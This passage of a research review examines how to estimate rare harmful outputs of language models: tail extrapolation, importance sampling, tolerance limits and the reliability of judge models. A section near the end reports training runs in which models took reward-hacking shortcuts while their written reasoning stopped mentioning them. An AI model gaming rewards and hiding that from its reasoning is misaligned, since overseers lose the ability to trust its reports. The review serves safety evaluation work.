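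They also tried repeated sampling, with 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts, the tail fit had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for using the highest p in the test set. The elicitation probabilities were much higher in this experiment, which partly explains the smaller errors.

### Why a forecast is not a tolerance limit

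None of these forecasts has a confidence bound, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. An upper tolerance limit with 95% confidence should be too low in at most 5% of samples, but the tail fit's forecasts of the highest p were too low 34% of the time.

On average, one prompt in n exceeds Q(n), so even if a developer knew Q(n) exactly, at least one of n independent prompts would exceed it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. To be 95% sure that none of n prompts exceeds a limit, the developer needs a limit that only about one prompt in 20n exceeds, plus an allowance for the error in estimating that limit from a sample.

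*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into three parts. Random noise in the highest scores tends to make the forecast too high when the line uses ten of them. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. Third, the forecast is too low when the test set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that users will eventually send.

In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are unusually effective attacks. Like the oily joints, these attacks can be missing from the test sample. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of them about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 contains at least one about 94% of the time. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts cannot predict how the model will respond to the attacks.

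Forecasts were also inaccurate on real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and calculated the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example chosen to show a large error, a forecast extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

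To fix this, they train the model so that its tail follows the line more closely. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Like reducing the spread of bond strength, it changes the product instead of the statistics. But the training samples included the rare attacks, so the training doesn't protect against a kind of prompt that nobody has thought of.

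### Estimating the probability for one prompt

If a prompt's p is one in 10,000, a tester who samples ordinary answers has to wait for 10,000 of them, on average, to see one harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with *importance sampling*. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. The estimate from k answers is

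(1/k) Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(x_i) and q(x_i) are the probabilities of that answer under the original model and the altered copy. A harmful answer that the copy gives 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer.

Angell and colleagues tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

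The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate may be wrong. If the altered copy seldom gives a kind of harmful answer that the original does give, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

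A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated p for the model Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 0.15% with the most harmful rewording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request rose from zero to 14%. These are the highest of 25 estimates, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical rewording, but they show why a safety claim needs a sample of prompts as well as a sample of answers.

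To predict the worst of n new prompts, Angell and colleagues use

P(highest p > τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n,

where F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an estimated p of τ or less. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the other 70% well. However, the rewordings came from only 309 requests, much like joints from 309 batches. They seem to have split the data by wording and not by request, in which case both parts contained versions of the same requests and the result says little about new ones. The formula also gives no chance of exceeding the highest p in the test set, so it cannot replace a tail model for much larger deployments.

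### Simulation on a severity scale

Some behaviours have a natural scale. A model that never stops writing wastes computing power, and a tester can measure the length of each answer in tokens. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use such scales in a method called RARETRAP, which works on any model that accepts prompts and returns answers:

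1. Generate 1,000 artificial prompts at random and measure the answers.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets a threshold.
3. Make random changes to these prompts, accepting only changes whose answers stay above the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target length.

Each round multiplies the probability by one tenth. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This required 3,700 answers, whereas the same number of independent random prompts would have produced only about one answer that long. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

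Eshra and colleagues present these percentages as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour, because the results depend on how the prompts are generated. The method builds each prompt as a string of tokens, using random numbers and the vocabulary of a small language model. Replacing that model can change the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. One Nemotron model exceeded 20,000 tokens on 55% of prompts from one source and 0.9% of prompts from another. With a common source of prompts, the estimates for ten open-weight models range from 0.13% to 100%.

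In four cases that could also be sampled directly, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The paper does not claim accuracy for much smaller probabilities. The method also needs increasingly severe answers leading up to the event, so the search would have nothing to guide it toward a failure that appears suddenly, with no milder version.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

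Wu and Hilton (2024) formulated a different problem, *low-probability estimation*, in which the task is to estimate how often a model outputs a particular token on random inputs. The model always chooses its most likely next token, so each input has only one possible output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using Wu and Hilton's benchmark of eight input distributions and three small models.

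Their method also uses a series of increasing thresholds, but it works on the model's *activations*, the numbers the model calculates internally while processing an input. It measures severity as the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The event happens when this margin rises above zero, so the margin plays the same role as a joint's strength minus its specification limit.

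Parulekar and Liu compared this method with Wu and Hilton's methods. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Another method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that n inputs yield n² artificial activations. It assumes the two parts are independent, although they may not be, and it tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

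The ranking of the two methods depended on how heavily the scoring rule penalised underestimates. When the rule penalised errors in either direction about equally, the new method scored better on two of the three models and tied on the third. When it penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method scored better because it tended to overestimate. Neither method provides a confidence level.

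The benchmark's "true" values are also estimates. Wu and Hilton obtained them from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times. The models have at most four layers, so the results provide little evidence about whether these methods would work on a large commercial model.

The probabilities in these experiments are not comparable with one another, because different things vary at random:

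| Work | What varies at random | What the probability describes |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The prompt, from a set written for one topic, and the answer | The highest chance of the behaviour among n prompts |
| Angell and colleagues | The answer to one fixed prompt | How often that prompt produces a harmful answer |
| Eshra and colleagues | The artificial prompt (for the two commercial models, also the answer) | How often an answer reaches a given severity |
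| Parulekar and Liu | The input, from a specified distribution | How often the model's top choice is a given token |

### Zeros and noisy estimates

Repeated sampling often finds no harmful answers to a prompt, which gives an estimated p of zero and a score of minus infinity. The tester then cannot calculate a mean or standard deviation of the scores. With 100 answers per prompt, about 80% of the example prompts would have an estimate of zero. For this reason, Jones and colleagues could not use their normal-theory baseline with repeated sampling. The tail fit avoids the problem if at least ten prompts have estimates above zero.

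Replacing the zeros with a small number lets the calculation run, but the choice of number affects the result. The table shows typical limits for the example prompts, using 100 answers per prompt.

| Value of p used | Limit for 95% of prompts | Limit for 99.9999% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 3.3% | 43% |
| Estimates, with zeros replaced by 0.1% | 1.9% | 17% |
| Estimates, with zeros replaced by 0.0001% | 1.7% | 49% |

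Both substitutes give a 95/95 limit below 2.2%, but 5% of these prompts exceed 2.2%, so the 95% confidence no longer holds. Angell and colleagues excluded prompts with a direct estimate of zero from their comparison and raised estimates below one in a million to that value. That is reasonable for comparing two estimation methods, but a safety claim cannot leave out the prompts that look safest or assign them an arbitrary value.

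A Clopper–Pearson interval remains valid when none of the sampled answers is harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that its lower bound is then zero, and so uninformative, but the upper bound matters more for a safety claim. If none of 100 sampled answers to a prompt is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers to that prompt is about 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 answers, again with none harmful.

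Estimates above zero can also be noisy. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. (Angell and colleagues print the upper end as 0.018%, which must be an error because it is below the estimate.) With 100 answers, a single harmful one moves the estimate from zero to 1%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the counts directly, assuming the underlying probabilities follow a beta distribution. This separates sampling noise from real differences between prompts and handles zero counts, but its conclusions about the worst prompts depend on the beta distribution's tail.

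### A limit with both percentages

One method, from Davidov, Feldman and colleagues' *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), provides both a coverage and a confidence level. It counts the answers a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. It treats prompts with no unsafe answer as *censored*, so a run of 100 safe answers means only that the first unsafe one comes later.

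One method predicts a safe number of answers for each prompt and uses a separate set of prompts to adjust the predictions. It aims to ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the first unsafe answer comes no earlier than predicted for at least a share 1 − α of new prompts. This bound has the form of a tolerance limit and doesn't assume a particular distribution. The prompts must be drawn independently from the same population as future ones, and the tester must decide how many answers to collect for each prompt before seeing any of them.

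The guarantee requires many prompts. The proven coverage is the target coverage, 1 − α, minus a margin of at least √(7 × ln(1/δ)/m), where m is the number of prompts used for the adjustment and 1 − δ is the confidence level. A tester who aims for 95% coverage therefore needs at least 8,400 prompts to guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The margin is a worst-case bound, so actual coverage may be much closer to the target.

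### Deployment volumes

If the tester can calculate p exactly, Wilks's method is simpler. The highest p among 59 random prompts is the 95/95 limit. But in a deployment with a billion prompts, a limit that covers 95% of them can leave 50 million above it, and one that covers 99.9999% can still leave 1,000.

Without an assumption about the tail, the 99.9999% limit requires about three million prompts. That is feasible if a single pass gives p, since Jones and colleagues generated 1.9 million prompts for their experiments. If p has to come from repeated sampling, 10,000 answers per prompt would add up to 30 billion answers, and each p would still be only an estimate.

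## Whether a continuous safety score can stand for a harmful output

Nobody can read 30 billion answers, so software has to identify the harmful ones, usually by scoring each answer. The software may be a *judge model*, a second language model that rates severity, often from 1 to 5, or a *classifier*, a model trained for moderation, whose score usually lies between 0 and 1. Instead of scoring answers, a tester can also calculate the probability that the model being tested will produce a target phrase.

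A tester can compute a tolerance limit from any of these numbers, but the limit applies to the score. It supports a claim about harm only if the score is a good *surrogate*, a quantity measured in place of the outcome that matters. With bond strength this is hardly an issue, because a joint holds 10 N exactly when its strength is at least 10 N. The bond test met four conditions that a safety score may not:

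1. A threshold on the score, fixed in advance, separates failures from passes.
2. The tester knows the instrument's error, and it is small enough not to change the result.
3. The scores come from one population, and the tester can justify the shape of its distribution.
4. The link between score and outcome holds in use, even after someone changes the product.

Answer length, which Eshra and colleagues measured, meets most of these conditions. If the harm is wasted computing power, an answer of 20,000 tokens is itself the failure, and software can count tokens exactly, which is much easier than measuring harmful content. Only the third condition is in doubt, because the results depend on how the tester generates the prompts.

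### Where failure begins

The 10 N requirement comes from the load the joint must bear. On a severity scale, the threshold depends on the wording of the levels, and researchers set it at different points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares safety judges with human raters, counts an answer as harmful from level 3 of 5, "partial compliance". *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health counselling by language models, sets the threshold at level 2. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) passes an answer only if two judge models both give it a perfect score.

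Even with an agreed threshold, results can differ between judges. In *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026), four judge models rated the same 350 edited images, and the share given the top severity score ranged from 62.9% to 81.7%.

A target-phrase probability has no natural threshold either. Jones and colleagues tried five values from 0.1 to 0.9. A tester could justify one of them based on how many times an attacker might repeat a prompt, but would have to choose it before the test.

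### Calibrating a judge

An engineer can check a force gauge with known weights. The nearest equivalent for a judge model is a set of answers that people have labelled. Researchers usually report the match as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because most answers in a safety test are harmless. Two judges that each flagged a random 1% of answers would agree 98% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

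In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave judge models the same answers in six languages. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but a similar measure that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.09. Most judges were more consistent on answers about violence and crime.

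Some comparisons of judges with people are encouraging. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a judge with people on English, Chinese and mixed-language answers. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) did the same for answers in three Indian languages, and *Chain of Risk* (2026) did it for the answers and written reasoning of reasoning models.

| Work | Kappa between judge model and people, harmful or not |
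|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | 0.86 |
| *IndicSafeEval* | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| *Chain of Risk* | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| *MHSafeEval* | 0.33 to 0.39 |

Raw agreement for counselling was 78% to 87% despite the low figures, which implies that one label dominated the sample. Different judge models also give conflicting verdicts. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, kappa between pairs of judge models ranged from 0.47 to 0.66.

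Human labels are an imperfect standard too. Five people labelled 60 conversations for *PowerBench* (2026), a test of requests that would shift power from one party to another. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.62 on whether the model had refused and lower on whether the answer was harmful. No candidate judge model's harmfulness scores matched their labels well enough to be useful, so the paper leaves those scores out.

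The least favourable evidence comes from answers to adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human ratings of 6,642 such answers, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The paper then tested four other judges on these answers. For one judge and one target model, the chance that a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%, so moving the score threshold could not have helped much.

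These four judges faced an unusually hard test because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. They would do better on ordinary traffic, but a safety claim about rare failures depends on these borderline cases. Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem, because on several kinds of request the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human raters.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

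A judge model's readings also depend on its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 versions of the same instructions and had it assess six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Most of the variation came from superficial rewording rather than a different method of judging.

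For MiniMax M2, the rate ranged from 0% to 4.2% depending on the wording. Each wording gave about 380 valid verdicts per model. If the requests were a random sample, the 0% result would easily support a 95/95 claim, while the 4.2% result would support 95% reliability with only about 73% confidence. Because the answers were identical, whether the model passed would depend only on the wording. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was most accurate. The effect of wording also varied by topic, from 39.6 percentage points for copyright to zero for harassment.

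Changing the judge has a similar effect. *BMMS* (2026) measures how often models break their own developers' rules. On the same 40 test cases, three judges put GPT-4o's rate of serious violations at 22.5%, 35.0% and 42.5%.

A consistent bias does little harm when the aim is to rank models. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), three judges ranked 20 models in almost the same order, although one graded about 0.08 points above the overall average of 0.52 and the other two graded below it. A force gauge that reads 0.5 N too high can still show which of two adhesives is stronger, but a reading of 10 N doesn't show that an adhesive holds 10 N.

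### Two clusters instead of one curve

Normal-theory tolerance limits fit many safety scores poorly because models tend either to refuse or to comply, so the scores cluster at the two ends of the scale.

Stewart and colleagues examined scores for 81 models on HELM Safety, a public suite of benchmarks. On three of its four sets of harmful requests, 92% to 94% of answers received a perfect score from both judges. Suppose 93% of answers score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is then 0.93 and the standard deviation 0.26. If the scores were normally distributed, 95% of them would be above 0.51, but only 93% are. These scores contain no more information than a count of passes, as with the latches recorded as 1 and 0.

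The scores in the fourth set, HarmBench, varied more, but Stewart and colleagues found that they measure more than one property. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. A statistical model that gave each language model a single "refusal ability" predicted the hidden results less well than one with separate abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. The first two abilities correlated at 0.79 with each other, but only at 0.45 and 0.60 with the third. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising danger.

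Averaging these results is a little like averaging a joint's strength with its electrical resistance. A tester could instead set a separate limit for each property, but would then have to divide the allowed error among the limits.

### What a target phrase leaves out

A target-phrase probability has almost no instrument error. Its weakness is the link with harm.

Jones and colleagues used three stand-ins for useful instructions about a dangerous substance: the probability of a specific sentence, the probability of a key word in that sentence given the words before it, and the share of sampled answers that contained the key word anywhere. They acknowledge that the sentence's probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions.

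Leaving out other wordings of a harmful answer understates the risk. If the target phrase is a complete harmful answer, its probability is only a lower bound on the probability of harm. A tolerance limit of 3% on the phrase's probability for most prompts therefore puts no upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer. Scoring a key word can also overstate harm, because a warning against mixing two chemicals names them both.

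If the phrase is only the start of an answer, even the lower bound fails, because a model can begin by agreeing and then give nothing useful. In 2023, researchers often counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By 2024, some were using scoring methods meant to exclude replies that agreed to help but gave no real help.

More recently, *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested attacks including one that repeatedly alters a prompt to make an agreeable reply more likely. Across the attacks whose progress the researchers tracked, further optimisation did not clearly increase how harmful human raters found the answers. However, the raters saw only answers that a judge had already flagged, so further optimisation may still have produced harmful answers more often.

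### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have faced the problem of surrogates for decades. Waiting for patients in a trial to die or recover can take years, so they would like to measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

Irregular heartbeats are a well-known example of a surrogate that failed. They predict sudden death in people who have had a heart attack, and they predicted death well among untreated patients. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reducing them with drugs did not save lives. By 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on two of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

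In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice had set out what a surrogate needs beyond correlation. A test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the outcome. The main condition is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

In other words, once a researcher knows the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help predict the outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate.

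Bond strength meets this condition for the 10 N requirement because a joint that can bear 12 N will hold 10 N whichever adhesive the manufacturer used. For a language model, the "treatment" is any change to the model or its use, such as new training, new instructions or a new kind of attack. A judge calibrated before such a change may not meet the condition after it.

A tester who relies on a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its answers, can miss a decline in refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) gave eight models further training on harmless data. Some of them became less likely to refuse harmful requests, but a probe on their activations could still identify the requests as harmful. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) likewise argues that detecting harmful requests does not show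 that a model behaves safely, and it measures predicted harmfulness and predicted refusal separately.

### When training acts on the score

A safety score is most likely to stop tracking harmful outputs when developers train a model to improve the score itself. Training then rewards any change that improves the score, including changes that leave the outputs as harmful as before.

Google found an example in its models' *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Models that write out their reasoning often mention such shortcuts, so developers can look for them there. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the company's safety work on that model. The accompanying report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which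 a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number taken without mention rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking, because mentions of shortcuts fell. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

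*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a related result with openly available models. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The model still learned to take shortcuts, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

Selecting answers by their score can have a similar effect without any training. Some attacks try a prompt up to 10,000 times and stop when a judge flags an answer. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, such an attack has a 63% chance of being counted as a success against a model that never gives a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that people consider harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved the top-ranked attack to last place.

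Developers can reduce this risk by keeping one judge out of training and using it only for testing. They still need new human labels after each major change, because two judges may make the same errors.

### Using the score to sharpen a count

A tester does not have to choose between trusting a score and ignoring it. People can label a random sample of answers, which keeps human judgement as the outcome, while a judge model scores a much larger set. The tester then uses the scores to correct for chance differences between the sample and the larger set:

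estimated harmful rate = rate in the labelled sample − β × (average score in the sample − average score in the full set).

Statisticians call the score a *control variate*. The best β is the covariance of score and outcome divided by the variance of the score.

Suppose people label 500 answers and find 50 harmful, or 10%. The judge flags 15% of those 500 answers but only 13% of the full set of 50,000. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly too many bad answers. With a β of 0.65, the estimate falls to

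10% − 0.65 × (15% − 13%) = 8.7%.

If the correlation between the judge's flags and the human labels is 0.75, the standard error falls from 1.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

In general, if ρ is the correlation between score and outcome and the full set is very large, the correction divides the variance by 1 − ρ². Each human label is then worth

1/(1 − ρ²)

ordinary labels. A correlation of 0.8 gives a gain of 2.8, so 500 labels are as informative as about 1,400. A correlation of 0.5 gives only 1.3.

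*Prediction-powered inference* (2023) applies this idea to the predictions of any machine-learning model and gives confidence intervals. The judge can be biased without making the estimate wrong on average, because the labelled sample measures the bias, provided the labelled answers are a random sample from the same population as the rest. A poor judge makes the confidence interval wider but still valid, so this method is much safer than a tolerance limit on the score.

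### Why the gain disappears for rare failures

The correlation depends on both the judge's quality and how common failures are. For example, a judge might flag 90% of harmful answers and 5% of safe ones.

| True harmful rate | Share of flagged answers that are harmful | Correlation ρ | Value of one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.36 | 1.15 |
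| 0.1% | 2% | 0.12 | 1.01 |

At a harmful rate of 0.1%, almost every flag is a false alarm, so a flag from the judge is weak evidence that an answer is harmful. For rare failures, ρ² is roughly the share of failures the judge catches times the share of its flags that are correct. A gain of 2.8 requires a product of 0.64, for example 80% for each. To achieve those shares at a harmful rate of 0.1%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one safe answer in 5,000.

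If only 22% of flags are correct, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the gain for rare failures is at most about 1.3, even if the judge misses nothing. The high kappas in other work are consistent with this limit. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* included extra unsafe answers in its sample, and *Chain of Risk* used a balanced sample. The same judges would have lower kappas where failures are rare.

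The simplest version of prediction-powered inference sets β to 1, which can increase the variance of the estimate. With the judge in the table and a harmful rate of 1%, the variance is almost five times that of an estimate from the human labels alone. Later versions choose β from the data and avoid most of this increase.

The labelled sample may also contain no failures, which happens about 61% of the time with 500 labels and a harmful rate of 0.1%. The tester then can't estimate β, and the usual confidence intervals, which rely on a normal approximation, are unreliable. An exact bound based on the number of failures still works.

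### Conformal tail-risk control

Another method, *conformal tail-risk control*, proposed in 2025, adjusts a filter to compensate for an imperfect judge. It is meant to limit the harm in the worst answers rather than the average harm across all answers. A developer might require that the worst 5% of answers have an average human-rated severity below a chosen level.

The language model drafts several answers to each prompt, and the system discards those whose judge score is above a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the developer collects human ratings of draft answers to a calibration set of prompts. For each possible cut-off, the method sorts the human ratings of the answers that would remain and estimates the severity of the tail from their weighted average. It then picks a cut-off for which the estimate, plus an allowance for sampling error, meets the requirement.

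The guarantee therefore applies to severity as people rate it, even though only the judge scores answers once the system is in use. If the judge's scores often differ from people's ratings, the cut-off has to be stricter, and the system discards more good answers. If the judge gives some of the worst answers low scores, there may be no cut-off strict enough.

This method sets up a safeguard, whereas a reliability test checks a finished product. It also needs enough human ratings to include the tail. With 500 calibration prompts, a requirement on the worst 1% depends on about five of them. As with the other methods, the guarantee covers only prompts like those in the calibration set, and it no longer holds if the developer later trains the model against the judge.

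### The case for grades and the case for counts

Graded scores record differences that a pass/fail count discards. An answer with a few vague hints is less dangerous than one with complete instructions, and a developer comparing two versions of a model would want to know which kind each one gives. Judges can also match people fairly well on a full scale. In *Chain of Risk*, judges and people gave the same score from 1 to 5 on 85% to 87% of a small sample of 80 examples. *RAG-Safety-Bench* found that trends were generally consistent across judges even when the absolute figures differed. Grades therefore suit development well, where the aim is to find out whether a change has helped.

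A count is usually better for demonstrating a level of safety. It needs only one judgement per answer, safe or unsafe, which people and judge models agree on more easily than a grade. In *IndicSafeEval*, agreement between the judge model and people was consistently higher for safe-or-unsafe labels than for grades. A count also doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, so a separate cluster of failures, like the oily joints, doesn't invalidate it.

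Counting failures still depends on the person or model that labels the answers. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe answers would fail a perfectly safe model in 95% of 59-answer tests. People can correct this by reading every flagged answer and counting only the real failures.

Missed failures are harder to correct. In *MHSafeEval*, the judge caught between 91.5% and 95.2% of the responses that human raters considered harmful. At 91.5%, a model with a 5% harmful rate would appear to have a harmful rate of about 4.6%, and a 95/95 claim would take 64 answers instead of 59. This correction is small, but it assumes that the judge catches the same share of failures in the new test. Checking that requires people to read a random sample of the answers the judge passed. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of those answers is harmful takes 2,995 human labels with no failures.
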